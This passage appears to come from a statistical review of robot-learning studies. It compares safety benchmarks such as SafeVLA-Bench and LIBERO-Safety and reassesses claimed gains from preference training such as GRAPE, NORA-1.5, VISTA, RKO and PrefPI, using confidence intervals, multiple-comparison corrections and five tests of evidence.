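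Comparing two policies is harder still. If the old policy collides in three of 20 trials and the new one in none of 20, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.23. The old policy would need at least five collisions for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Detecting a fall in the collision rate from 2% to 1% with 80% power takes about 2,300 trials per policy.

Researchers can learn more from each trial by measuring a continuous quantity, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle or the greatest contact force. A policy that regularly passes within a few millimetres of a glass is likely to hit one eventually, and researchers can see that risk in the distances before the first collision.

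### Eight rules in place of one

Fan and colleagues' SafeVLA-Bench uses continuous measurements of this kind. It records forces, positions and joint torques while a policy runs on the unchanged LIBERO tasks or on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, then checks the recording against eight families of rules. The last column gives the share of LIBERO episodes that broke each rule, counting only episodes where the rule applied.

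| Rule | Limit | Broken on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | no measurement |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | no measurement |
| Greatest force of any recorded contact | 200 N | 12.2% |
| Movement of an object that is not the target | 5 mm | 9.7% |
| Tilt of the held object while the robot carries it | 15° | 13.4% |
| Downward slip of the held object in the grip | 2 cm | 0% |
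| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m | 0% |
| Arm touching itself | any contact | 1.9% |

A force of 200 N is roughly the weight of 20 kg. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense. For example, there is no tilt rule for putting a wine bottle into a rack, which requires tilting the bottle, or for tasks with empty bowls or sealed packages. On LIBERO, four of the eight families produce all the violations.

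For a rule that a signal $s(t)$ must stay below a limit $\tau$, the benchmark calculates the smallest margin over the whole episode:

$$\rho=\min_t\,\big(\tau-s(t)\big)$$

An episode is safe if no applicable rule has a negative margin. The *safety rate* is the share of safe episodes. Fan and colleagues report it alongside the success-but-unsafe rate and a *Violation Severity Index*, which measures how far the robot went past a limit:

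$$d=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,-\rho)}{s_{\text{severe}}-\tau}\right)$$

The level $s_{\text{severe}}$ is usually twice the limit. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and one of 400 N or more scores 1. An arm that touches itself also scores 1. Each episode receives its worst score across all rules, and the index is the average over all episodes, with safe ones counted as zero.

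The fifteen policies that succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO trials each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. Policies that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 94.2% of the time and was safe in 72.0% of episodes, while the older OpenVLA succeeded 69.4% of the time and was safe in 77.4%. On the kitchen tasks, each policy broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful episodes. In one group of five policies tested on those tasks from the same starting conditions, success ranged from 43% to 82%, but the safety rate stayed between 49% and 52%.

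A policy can lower its success-but-unsafe rate by failing more often. OpenVLA has the lowest rate on LIBERO, at 10.8%, largely because it succeeds less often. Dividing this rate by the success rate gives the share of successes that broke a rule. That share is 15.6% for OpenVLA and 18.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, so the two are much closer than their success-but-unsafe rates of 10.8% and 18.1% suggest. On the Object suite, OpenVLA had no unsafe successes, but 14.5% of its episodes were unsafe failures.

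Safety rates depend heavily on the limits. The average rate on LIBERO is 78.1% with the 200 N force limit, 60.9% with 100 N and 87.0% with 500 N. Fan and colleagues took 200 N from a technical specification for robots that work next to people, although these scenes contain no people. They chose 5 mm to separate touching an object from pushing it. Neither limit marks the point at which something breaks. The policies' ranking changes less when the limits change moderately, so the benchmark is better suited to comparing policies than to measuring how safe one of them is.

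Some violations may also result more from the task than from the policy. When the robot had to move an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. Preference training can't prevent such violations if there are no safe successes to learn from.

### Training on safe and unsafe successes

Fan and colleagues used these rules to label the preference pairs for the DPO experiment described earlier. They ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 training positions in LIBERO's Spatial suite. Of the 1,600 attempts, 1,577 succeeded, and 202 of those successes broke a rule, almost always by pushing another object more than 5 mm. They then paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting position to create the 607 pairs, which an ordinary success check could not have ranked.

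The counts below, for 200 new episodes per policy, follow from the printed percentages.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 170 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Best copying baseline | 176 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| DPO, first run | 189 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, second run | 178 | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| DPO, third run | 176 | 22 | 1 | 1 |

The best of the three DPO runs was safe in 94.5% of episodes, compared with an average of 90.8% across all three. The success-but-unsafe rate alone can overstate a safety gain. In the second run, unsafe successes fell by 13, but unsafe failures rose from one to five, so total unsafe episodes fell by only 9. Measured by clean deliveries, the second and third runs hardly differ from the best copying baseline.

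Tested separately, only the first training run is significantly safer than the base policy (z-test, p ≈ 0.002). The other two have p-values of about 0.18 and 0.30. Pooling all three gives 545 safe episodes out of 600, against 170 out of 200 for the base policy, and a p-value of about 0.02. But the pooled test assumes that the 600 episodes are independent, and they come from only three policies, all tested from the same 200 starts. A t-test that counts each training run as one observation, and takes the base policy's 85.0% as exact, gives a p-value of about 0.09 and a confidence interval from 2 points worse than the base policy to 14 points better.

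All three runs improved on the base policy, so a real gain is likely, but its size is very uncertain. A few more training runs would help most, and each took less than an hour on one graphics card. Publishing the outcome of every episode would also let readers run McNemar's test.

The gain is also narrow. Two of the ten tasks, picking up a bowl that stands on a ramekin and picking up one next to a cookie box, account for 24 of the base policy's 29 unsafe successes. On these two tasks, the DPO policies averaged about 12. On the other eight, unsafe successes fell from five to an average of four. The DPO policies mostly learned to disturb neighbouring objects less often in two layouts. That is an improvement, but Fan and colleagues did not test other kinds of violation, so the results don't show whether the same training would reduce hard impacts or spills.

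After DPO, the frequency of violations fell more than their average severity. Dividing the severity index by the share of unsafe episodes gives an average severity in those episodes of about 0.71 for the base policy and 0.65 after DPO. If all the violations were displaced objects, 0.71 would correspond to a push of 8.6 mm. The true average push could be longer, since every push beyond 10 mm scores 1.

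The same rules labelled the training pairs and graded the resulting policy, so the policy could learn unsafe behaviour that the rules miss as well as the behaviour they were meant to encourage. For example, the rules count a bowl as untouched if it ends up 4.9 mm from where it started, and they don't limit the arm's speed.

Scoring the finished policies with a measure not used in the labelling would address this. Fan and colleagues already have a candidate, a ninth rule for twisting loads on the arm, which they left out of the scoring because they could not justify a limit for it. On three other policies, it flagged 4% to 6.5% of episodes, mostly ones that had passed the existing rules. Rescoring 600 stored episodes with it took 1.3 seconds, so applying it to the DPO runs would take almost no time. People could also watch videos of both policies without knowing which was which and mark anything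 they would not want in their kitchen.

Safety rates from different test setups are also hard to compare. The same base policy was safe in 75.5% of 200 Spatial episodes in the main LIBERO results and in 85.0% of episodes in the DPO study, which used different starting positions and a different time limit. This 9.5-point gap is larger than DPO's average gain, so comparing the trained policy's 90.8% with the 75.5% would more than double the apparent benefit.

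### Cumulative costs and early stops

Two other measures that often appear beside collision rates count violations differently. One comes from SafeVLA, a training method that Borong Zhang, Yuhao Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025. *SafeDojo* (2026) places SafeVLA and GRAPE in the same group, as methods that build safety into the policy itself. SafeVLA does not learn from preference pairs, however. It uses constrained reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error to collect reward while keeping its violations within a budget. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the formulation, which can be written as

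$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c^{(j)}_t\Big]\le d_j\ \text{ for each rule } j$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c^{(j)}_t$ is the cost of breaking rule $j$ at that step, $d_j$ is the budget for that rule, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

Collision rate and cumulative cost can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose two policies are each tested in 100 trials. Policy A touches an obstacle for one step in 30 trials, and policy B scrapes along an obstacle for 20 steps in 5 trials. A has the higher collision rate, 30% against 5%. With a cost of 1 per step of contact and no discounting, B has the higher average cost, 1.0 per trial against 0.3. Collision rate is the better measure if any contact ruins the trial, and cumulative cost is better if damage builds up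 with each step of contact.

The budget also applies to average cost, so a policy with an average cost of 0.1 meets a budget of 0.1 even if it keeps hitting something in one trial out of ten. *VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA's approach for this kind of soft constraint and argues for explicit constraints that act while the robot is moving.

SafeVLA's results come from a setting very different from the tabletop tasks in most preference studies. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), a mobile Stretch robot moves through simulated homes containing hazards such as blind spots, groups of fragile objects and dangerous equipment, and chooses one of 20 fixed actions at each step. A reduction in SafeVLA's cost is therefore not evidence for preference alignment, and its size can't be compared with GRAPE's 37.44%.

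The other measure comes from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has 75 simulated tasks with obstacles, moving objects, human hands and dangerous instructions. A physical trial stops at the first violation and counts as a failure, so the success-but-unsafe rate is zero by definition and the success rate is a stricter measure than on ordinary LIBERO. Because the trial stops, it can't have a second collision, and the results don't show how the rest of it would have gone.

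Cui and colleagues report the share of trials that ended in a collision separately from the success rate, and their results show how misleading the collision figure could be alone. In one test, the learned policy π0.5 had to move past unfamiliar objects held in human hands. It collided in 10.0% of trials and succeeded in 51.3%, so nearly 39% of trials failed without a collision. A conventional motion planner with full knowledge of the scene had no collisions and succeeded in 87% of trials. Much of the difference in success rate came from trials in which π0.5 hit nothing but still did not finish.

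Many of these failures were harmless. The arm stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, or carefully picked up the wrong object. Fan and colleagues found roughly the opposite. The results may differ because Cui and colleagues trained every policy on collision-free demonstrations, or because a 5 mm nudge does not end a trial under their rules. Training a policy to avoid collisions may make it hesitate more, and hesitating would lower its collision rate.

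The collision counts are also small. π0.5 collided in 12.7% of trials when trained on 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500, and Cui and colleagues present this as evidence that more data makes a policy safer. Five tasks with ten trials and three seeds each make 150 trials, so the comparison would be between 19 collisions with 50 demonstrations and 15 with 500, a difference that chance could easily produce.

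All eight VLAs in this study learned the benchmark's tasks by imitation, with no preference training on them. The benchmark would suit a DPO experiment well because its trials already have safety labels, and its strict success rate would reveal if a policy became safer only by stopping.

### Simulated force and the real robot

Contact force is the least trustworthy of the simulated measurements. The physics engine behind SafeVLA-Bench calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short, sharp impacts, and Fan and colleagues warn that the size of a force depends partly on the engine. On LIBERO, the typical force violation lasts a single control step, or 0.05 seconds. Counting only violations that lasted at least two steps removed 64% of the force violations and lowered the share of unsafe episodes among the fifteen most successful policies from 18–28% to 10–22%. The percentage therefore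 depends on how the simulator handles single-step contacts, although many successful episodes are unsafe under either definition.

A real robot could measure joint torque and self-contact fairly easily, because many arms already have the sensors. Measuring force requires calibrated sensors, and measuring the movement of other objects, which dominates the DPO result, requires cameras that track every object on the table.

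Fan and colleagues ran a pilot on an SO-101, a low-cost arm without usable force sensors. They fine-tuned SmolVLA on 200 demonstrations and ran four pick-and-place tasks ten times each. One author watched the videos and checked two of the eight rule families: whether another object visibly moved, and whether the held object slipped or fell too early. The robot succeeded in 26 of 40 trials, and 4 of those successes (15%, with a Wilson interval from 6% to 34%) were unsafe.

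In all four unsafe successes, the object slipped or fell before the intended release but still ended up in the box. The slip rule never fired in 14,400 simulated LIBERO episodes, including 800 with a version of SmolVLA. Part of the difference may come from the criterion, since the author counted any visible slip and the simulated rule requires 2 cm. The simulator may also make objects easier to hold than they are in reality. In that case, preference pairs labelled in simulation would contain almost no examples of slipping, and a policy trained on them would have little chance to learn to avoid it. The pilot did not include a preference-aligned policy, so nobody has yet tested whether DPO also improves safety on a real arm.

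## Which other published gains meet the same standard

A published gain is convincing when chance, a lucky training run, extra data and overlap between training and testing are all poor explanations for it. Five tests cover these possibilities:

1. The authors give the number of trials behind each success rate.
2. A 95% interval for the difference between the two policies excludes zero, after allowing for the number of comparisons.
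3. The gain holds over more than one training run.
4. The aligned policy beats a positive-only control trained on the same data.
5. The preference data exclude the test tasks. If the authors claim a gain only on practised tasks, new starting positions are enough.

The second test guards against picking a winner after the fact. A group that compares three useless variants with a baseline has up to a 14% chance of finding a significant difference for at least one of them. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the usual 5% by the number of comparisons $m$, which widens the interval:

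$$\hat p_{\text{new}}-\hat p_{\text{old}}\ \pm\ z_m\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{\text{new}}(1-\hat p_{\text{new}})}{n}+\frac{\hat p_{\text{old}}(1-\hat p_{\text{old}})}{n}}$$

The multiplier $z_m$ is 1.96 for one comparison, 2.24 for two, 2.39 for three and 2.50 for four. The intervals and p-values below are new calculations from the printed results that assume independent trials unless stated otherwise.

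Evaluating one trained policy repeatedly, as in CrossVLA, does not satisfy the third test. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of training on simulated and real data together, reports two evaluation sessions per policy and notes that measuring variation between training runs would require additional independently trained policies.

### GRAPE's 300 real trials

GRAPE succeeded in 151 of its 300 real-robot trials, against 97 for supervised fine-tuning and 118 for step-by-step DPO. The experiment also compared GRAPE with Octo, so $m$ is 3. The corrected intervals for GRAPE's lead are 9 to 27 points over supervised fine-tuning and 1 to 21 points over DPO. The z-test p-values are below 0.0001 and about 0.007, both under the corrected threshold of 0.0167. DPO's 7-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is less certain (p ≈ 0.07).

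The in-domain gain over supervised fine-tuning, which is borderline even without a correction, does not meet the standard on its own. GRAPE's in-domain lead over DPO, with 27 successes in 40 trials against 20, does not meet it either (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.17).

Zhang and colleagues also report the number of successes on each task. GRAPE beat the DPO version on 23 of the 30 tasks, tied on six and lost on one, so no single task produced its lead. But the size of the lead is surprisingly similar across tasks. With ten trials per task, chance should make it vary with a standard deviation of about 2.1 successes, but the actual standard deviation was 1.0. All policies started from the same object positions, which would reduce the variation, though probably not this much, since Cowling found only a weak correlation even between repeats of one policy from the same position. Zhang and colleagues do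 not describe blinding. The outcome of every trial would show whether the two policies succeeded and failed from the same starting positions.

They report no repeated training runs, which matters more for the lead over DPO than for the lead over supervised fine-tuning. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds of the success rate after preference training. The ordinary 95% interval for the lead over supervised fine-tuning would still exclude zero with $\sigma$ as high as 8 points. For the lead over DPO, which compares two preference-trained policies, $\sigma$ would have to stay below 3 points. In the SafeVLA-Bench study, the safety rates of three DPO runs had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, although part of that came from sampling.

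The experiment also had no positive-only control. The DPO version partly serves as one, because if both versions trained on the same attempts, extra data cannot explain GRAPE's lead. It is still unclear whether the test tasks overlap with the preference data. GRAPE's overall gain therefore passes the first two tests, fails the next two and cannot be judged on the fifth.

### NORA-1.5 and the best of three rewards

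*NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) avoids collecting new robot trials. Its policy proposes several movements for each recorded image, and the method scores each one by how close a predictive model expects it to bring the scene to a goal image, how close it is to the demonstrated movement, or both. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the higher-scoring movements.

The real-robot test used a Galaxea A1 arm, which was not in the pretraining data. Hung and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 1,000 demonstrations, then ran 13 tasks ten times each from fixed starting positions. They tried three ways of scoring the movements.

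| What the score rewards | Successes in 130 trials | Gain in points | 95% interval, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 74 | | |
| Next subgoal and demonstrated movement | 91 | 13.1 | 1 to 25 |
| Final goal and demonstrated movement | 80 | 4.6 | −7 to 17 |
| Demonstrated movement only | 75 | 0.8 | −11 to 13 |

The highlighted 13-point gain belongs to the best of the three variants. Its p-value is about 0.03 before correction for three comparisons, and after correction the interval runs from −1 to 27 points. If all three variants were equally good, the best would exceed their average by about 3.6 points by chance. Pooling the three gives 246 successes in 390 trials, a gain of 6 points with an interval from −4 to 16.

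A test that compares policies within each task is more favourable, because some tasks are far harder than others. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test gives a p-value of about 0.011, or 0.016 with the usual correction for small counts, just under the threshold of 0.0167. The best variant also did at least as well as the baseline on every task. The printed totals cannot settle such a close result, but McNemar's test could, because the starting positions matched. Its p-value would fall below the threshold if the two policies had different outcomes on no more than 43 of the 130 starts. Otherwise, a new test of only these two policies, with about 210 trials each, would have an 80% chance of detecting a true 13-point gain.

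Almost all of the gain came from the ten tasks that Hung and colleagues call unseen, where successes rose from 46 to 62 out of 100. On the three familiar tasks, successes rose from 28 to 29 out of 30. The preference pairs appear to come from the fine-tuning demonstrations, so they probably didn't include the unseen tasks. But at least two of the unseen tasks involve a mango, and one of the fine-tuning tasks was putting a mango in a basket. The plate and the distracting objects were new in the unseen mango tasks.

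The experiment had no control that simply trained for longer on the same demonstrations. The variant that rewards only closeness to the demonstrated movement is the nearest equivalent, and it gained one success. This suggests that the subgoal images matter, but each variant apparently had only one training run.

The reward also changes between benchmarks. The headline result uses the final goal alone on LIBERO and the final goal plus the demonstrated movement in Simpler-Env, while the robot result uses the subgoal version, which did best there. In Simpler-Env's main test, the headline version gained 4.9 points (77.9% to 82.8%), but the subgoal version gained only 1.1 and the final goal alone lost 1.5. On LIBERO, success rose from 94.5% to 95.0%. Each rate probably comes from 6,000 episodes, which gives an interval for the gain of −0.3 to 1.3 points. Fixing one reward in advance and using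 it everywhere would have supported a much stronger claim than picking the best one for each setting.

### VISTA and a benchmark used for tuning

*Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) introduces VISTA, a method meant to make policies rely more on the camera image. VISTA draws the path of moving points onto each training image and uses DPO to train OpenVLA to prefer the movement that matches the path over a movement taken from another example. It then trains the model by ordinary imitation without the drawn paths, while keeping its internal representations close to those of the path-trained version.

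All the tests were in simulation. On LIBERO, with 500 episodes per suite, the mean success rate rose from 76.3% to 79.4%, or from 1,525 to 1,588 successes in 2,000 episodes.

| LIBERO suite | Baseline | VISTA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 398 | 424 | 5.2 |
| Object | 443 | 458 | 3.0 |
| Goal | 412 | 421 | 1.8 |
| Long | 272 | 285 | 2.6 |

The interval for the average gain, calculated suite by suite, is 0.7 to 5.6 points (p ≈ 0.011). Chen and colleagues tested two versions of the final training stage. Correcting for two comparisons widens the interval to 0.4 to 5.9 points, which still excludes zero.

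But they chose the weight of one loss term by comparing success rates on the Spatial suite, which also shows the largest gain. If the chosen weight did well there partly by luck, that would inflate the final result. Over the other three suites, the gain is 2.5 points with an interval from −0.4 to 5.3. The LIBERO gain therefore passes the second test narrowly, and only when the suite used for tuning is included.

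The second benchmark, CALVIN, gives the robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before its first failure. Training uses three simulated environments and testing uses a fourth, so this result is better evidence of transfer. A VISTA version of OpenVLA-OFT completed an average of 4.02 instructions over 1,000 sequences, compared with 3.87 for the baseline. The standard error follows from the printed completion rates. If $P_k$ is the share of sequences with at least $k$ instructions completed, then the number completed, $X$, has

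$$\mathbb{E}[X]=\sum_{k=1}^{5}P_k,\qquad \text{Var}(X)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}(2k-1)P_k-\mathbb{E}[X]^2$$

VISTA's gain of 0.155 instructions over the OpenVLA-OFT baseline has a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.30 (p ≈ 0.04), given standard deviations of 1.59 for VISTA and 1.74 for the baseline. The original OpenVLA gained only 0.03 from the same method. After correction for these two comparisons, the interval for the OpenVLA-OFT gain includes zero. If the baseline and VISTA were tested on the same 1,000 sequences, a matched analysis of the existing results might give an interval that excludes zero.

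VISTA also trained for longer than its baseline. On the Spatial suite, it had 60,000 steps of DPO and another 20,000 steps of imitation after the baseline had stopped. Chen and colleagues tested a control there that trained by imitation on both the plain and the path-annotated examples for 100,000 steps, and it did worse than VISTA. A version with DPO but without the constraint on internal representations scored between the two. This is useful evidence that the preference loss has some effect, but it covers only one suite and apparently one training run per method.

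### Learning how someone wants clothes folded

The next study uses "preferences" in a sense closer to the usual one. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, trained two robot arms to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts in a particular way. Their method, RKO, starts with a diffusion policy that already folds the garment in a different way, and trains it on 60 demonstrations of the wanted fold and 60 of an unwanted one. It labels demonstrations as good or bad without pairing them, and gives more weight to good and bad examples that look alike.

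The evaluation covered nine tasks (three folds for each of three garments), with ten runs per task and policy. Each run scored between 0 and 1 based on how many of the correct picks and places the robot made. The baseline was an ordinary diffusion policy that copied the desired fold. The differences below are averages over the nine tasks, with intervals calculated from the reported standard deviations.

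| Training method | Mean score | Difference from copying | 95% interval, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0.56 | | |
| DPO | 0.55 | −0.01 | −0.11 to 0.09 |
| RPO, which weights pairs by similarity | 0.61 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| KTO, which needs no pairs | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| RKO | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.22 |

RKO scored higher than the copying baseline on all nine tasks. After correction for four comparisons, the interval for its gain runs from 0.01 to 0.25, so it narrowly meets the standard. KTO does not meet it after correction, though RKO's small lead over KTO could easily be due to chance. DPO's average was slightly lower than the baseline's, although Moletta and colleagues write that preference methods consistently outperform it.

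Their own statistical check gives a weaker result. They counted a score of at least 0.75 as a success and calculated the probability that RKO is better than copying, using tests with 20 to 95 demonstrations. The probability was 87% for one trousers task and 70.1% for one sleeves task, both well short of the 95% that researchers usually require. Turning the scores into successes and failures discards information, which may explain part of the difference.

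A difference in the printed averages makes the comparison harder to judge. All 36 averages for the preference methods are multiples of 0.005, as they would be if single scores came in steps of 0.05 and each policy had ten runs. Eight of the nine averages for the copying baseline, such as 0.701 and 0.453, are not. The baseline may have had more runs or a different scoring scheme. More runs would make RKO's lead more certain, but different scoring could undermine it. A table of individual scores would show which explanation is correct.

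The copying baseline also differs from RKO in more than its lack of unwanted examples. It started from a model trained on a separate folding task, whereas RKO started from a policy trained on 100 demonstrations of another way to fold the same garment. All policies shared 40 of the 60 good demonstrations, but an operator apparently collected the other 20 separately for each policy by taking over when that policy went wrong, although elsewhere the paper describes the good demonstrations as identical. Training the copying baseline from RKO's starting policy on RKO's 60 good demonstrations would isolate the effect of the unwanted examples.

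### PrefPI and behaviour the robot had never shown

Rho and colleagues set out to change how a robot does a task, not how often it succeeds. In PrefPI, the policy learns one version of the task from the trials that the user picked and another from all successful trials so far. It then exaggerates the difference between the two:

$$v=v_{\text{all}}+w\,(v_{\text{preferred}}-v_{\text{all}})$$

Here $v$ is the velocity that turns noise into a movement. With $w=1$ the policy imitates the preferred trials. Rho and colleagues used $w=5$ for π0.5, which pushes the policy beyond imitating those trials.

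A real robot arm lifted a cube to an average height of 10.7 cm at first and 19.8 cm after three rounds of 50 trials. The initial heights had a standard deviation of about 2.9 cm, but the final standard deviation is not reported. With 50 trials before and after, the confidence interval for the 9.1 cm increase would include zero only if the final standard deviation were above 30 cm, which is implausible for an average height of 20 cm. The result therefore passes the second test easily.

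The real experiment apparently followed one sequence of rounds for each preference, so it doesn't show how often the method would work this well. The simulated experiments used three seeds on LIBERO and five on RoboMimic. In one simulated lifting task, where the initial policy hardly varied its path, PrefPI reduced the policy's success rate to about 30%.

The RoboMimic experiments included a positive-only control, which repeatedly fine-tuned the policy on the preferred trials. The control hardly changed the robot's behaviour on three tasks where the preferred behaviour was rare at the start. PrefPI changed the behaviour more than any other method on two of these tasks. It also changed the behaviour on the third, a lifting task, but a method that first learns a reward from the preferences changed it more and succeeded more often. When the preference was for success and the starting policies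 succeeded about half the time, the control did slightly better than PrefPI on two of three tasks. Readers who compared PrefPI only with the starting policy would have credited the preference method with an improvement that the control could produce just as well.

### The claims side by side

In the table, "close" means the verdict depends on which reasonable analysis is chosen, and "part" means the evidence is incomplete or open to doubt. "Positions" means the authors tested practised tasks from new or varied starting positions. The fourth column is "no" when the authors report no repeated training. The table does not cover every paper in the field.

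| Claim | Trial counts | Interval excludes zero | Several training runs | Copying control | Test tasks kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE over supervised fine-tuning, 30 real tasks | yes | yes | no | no | unclear |
| GRAPE over DPO, same tasks | yes | yes | no | no | unclear |
| GRAPE over supervised fine-tuning, in-domain real tasks | yes | no | no | no | unclear |
| NORA-1.5 with DPO, 13 real tasks | yes | close | no | no | mostly |
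| VISTA on LIBERO | yes | close | no | part | no |
| VISTA on CALVIN | yes | close | no | no | yes |
| RKO over copying, cloth folding | part | close | no | part | positions |
| PrefPI, greater lifting height on a real arm | yes | yes | simulation only | simulation only | positions |
| Xia and colleagues over the base policy, block insertion | yes | yes | no | part | unclear |
| CrossVLA, OpenVLA over released checkpoints | part | yes | no | no | no |
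| FlowPRO over copying, four real tasks | part | yes | yes | part | positions |
| RedFlow over the base policy, three real tasks | yes | yes | no | simulation only | unclear |
| SafeVLA-Bench, DPO for safety over the base policy | yes | close | yes | yes | positions |

No claim passes all five tests without reservation. FlowPRO comes closest, and the reservations about it concern missing details rather than weak results. Wu and colleagues could probably resolve them from their records. FlowPRO's average lead of about 7 points on those four tasks would pass all five tests, as a claim about those tasks only, if the copying control did use the synthetic recovery movements and the counts for each training run confirm the reported rates.

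By contrast, Fan and colleagues report nearly everything a reader needs to judge the SafeVLA-Bench result, including enough to see that three training runs are too few for an effect of this size. Their study looks weaker than GRAPE in the second column mainly because they repeated the training and so measured variation between runs, which GRAPE's single run cannot reveal. A study that trains once should not get credit for a narrower interval, so the second column needs to be read together with the third.

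Several other verdicts depend on information the researchers probably already have. Hung and colleagues could run McNemar's test on their matched trials, and Chen and colleagues could compare their CALVIN sequences one by one. Zhang and colleagues could list their preference tasks. More detail about GRAPE's in-domain trials might help too, but 40 trials per policy are probably too few for a firm conclusion.

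The missing controls and repeated runs, however, require new experiments. Until someone runs them, GRAPE, RedFlow and the block-insertion study support the claim that particular trained policies beat their base policies on particular tasks. They don't establish how much of the improvement came from a preference loss, or how reliably that loss would produce it again.

### Whether early papers deserve a lower bar

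One could object that this standard is unfair to the first papers on a method. A proof of concept shows that something can work, and a small group can't be expected to run 12,000 trials, as FlowPRO did, before publishing an idea. GRAPE's test was also large for its time. Arkhangelskiy's survey reports about 300 real trials per policy in total for ECoT, another VLA study, and 15 per task for GR00T N1.

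The objection is right about claims that something is possible, because these need only one convincing example and a single training run can be enough. GRAPE shows that a policy trained on preferences between whole attempts can beat its supervised starting point on a real robot. PrefPI shows that a few rounds of feedback can produce far higher lifts than before. The cloth-folding study makes a plausible case that examples of an unwanted fold can help a robot learn the wanted one, though the scoring question needs an answer first.

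The defence doesn't cover claims about size, cause or superiority. Readers use "increases success by 51.79%" to judge how much improvement to expect, and "outperforms DPO" to choose a method. A claim that learning from failures caused the gain requires a control that learns only from successes. Hung and colleagues write in their abstract that reward-driven training "consistently improves performance", but one training run per reward can't show that the improvement is repeatable. The basic possibility was no longer in doubt when their paper appeared, about a year after GRAPE, or when VISTA followed a few months later.

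The defence also doesn't excuse leaving out the counts, an interval or a list of the preference tasks, since providing them requires no robot time. *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* (2026), a study of the random noise from which VLAs generate movements, shows that this is practical with a small sample. With 50 real trials per version, two corrections together raised GR00T N1.7 from 14 successes to 30. The paper gives an interval for every success rate and every difference, and notes that the interval includes zero for three of the four comparisons with only one correction.

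Even adding a control need not require more trials. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 trials with Octo, which succeeded in about 17 of them. Replacing Octo with a positive-only control would have required training another policy but no additional robot trials, and it would have given much better evidence of whether preferences were responsible for the gain.
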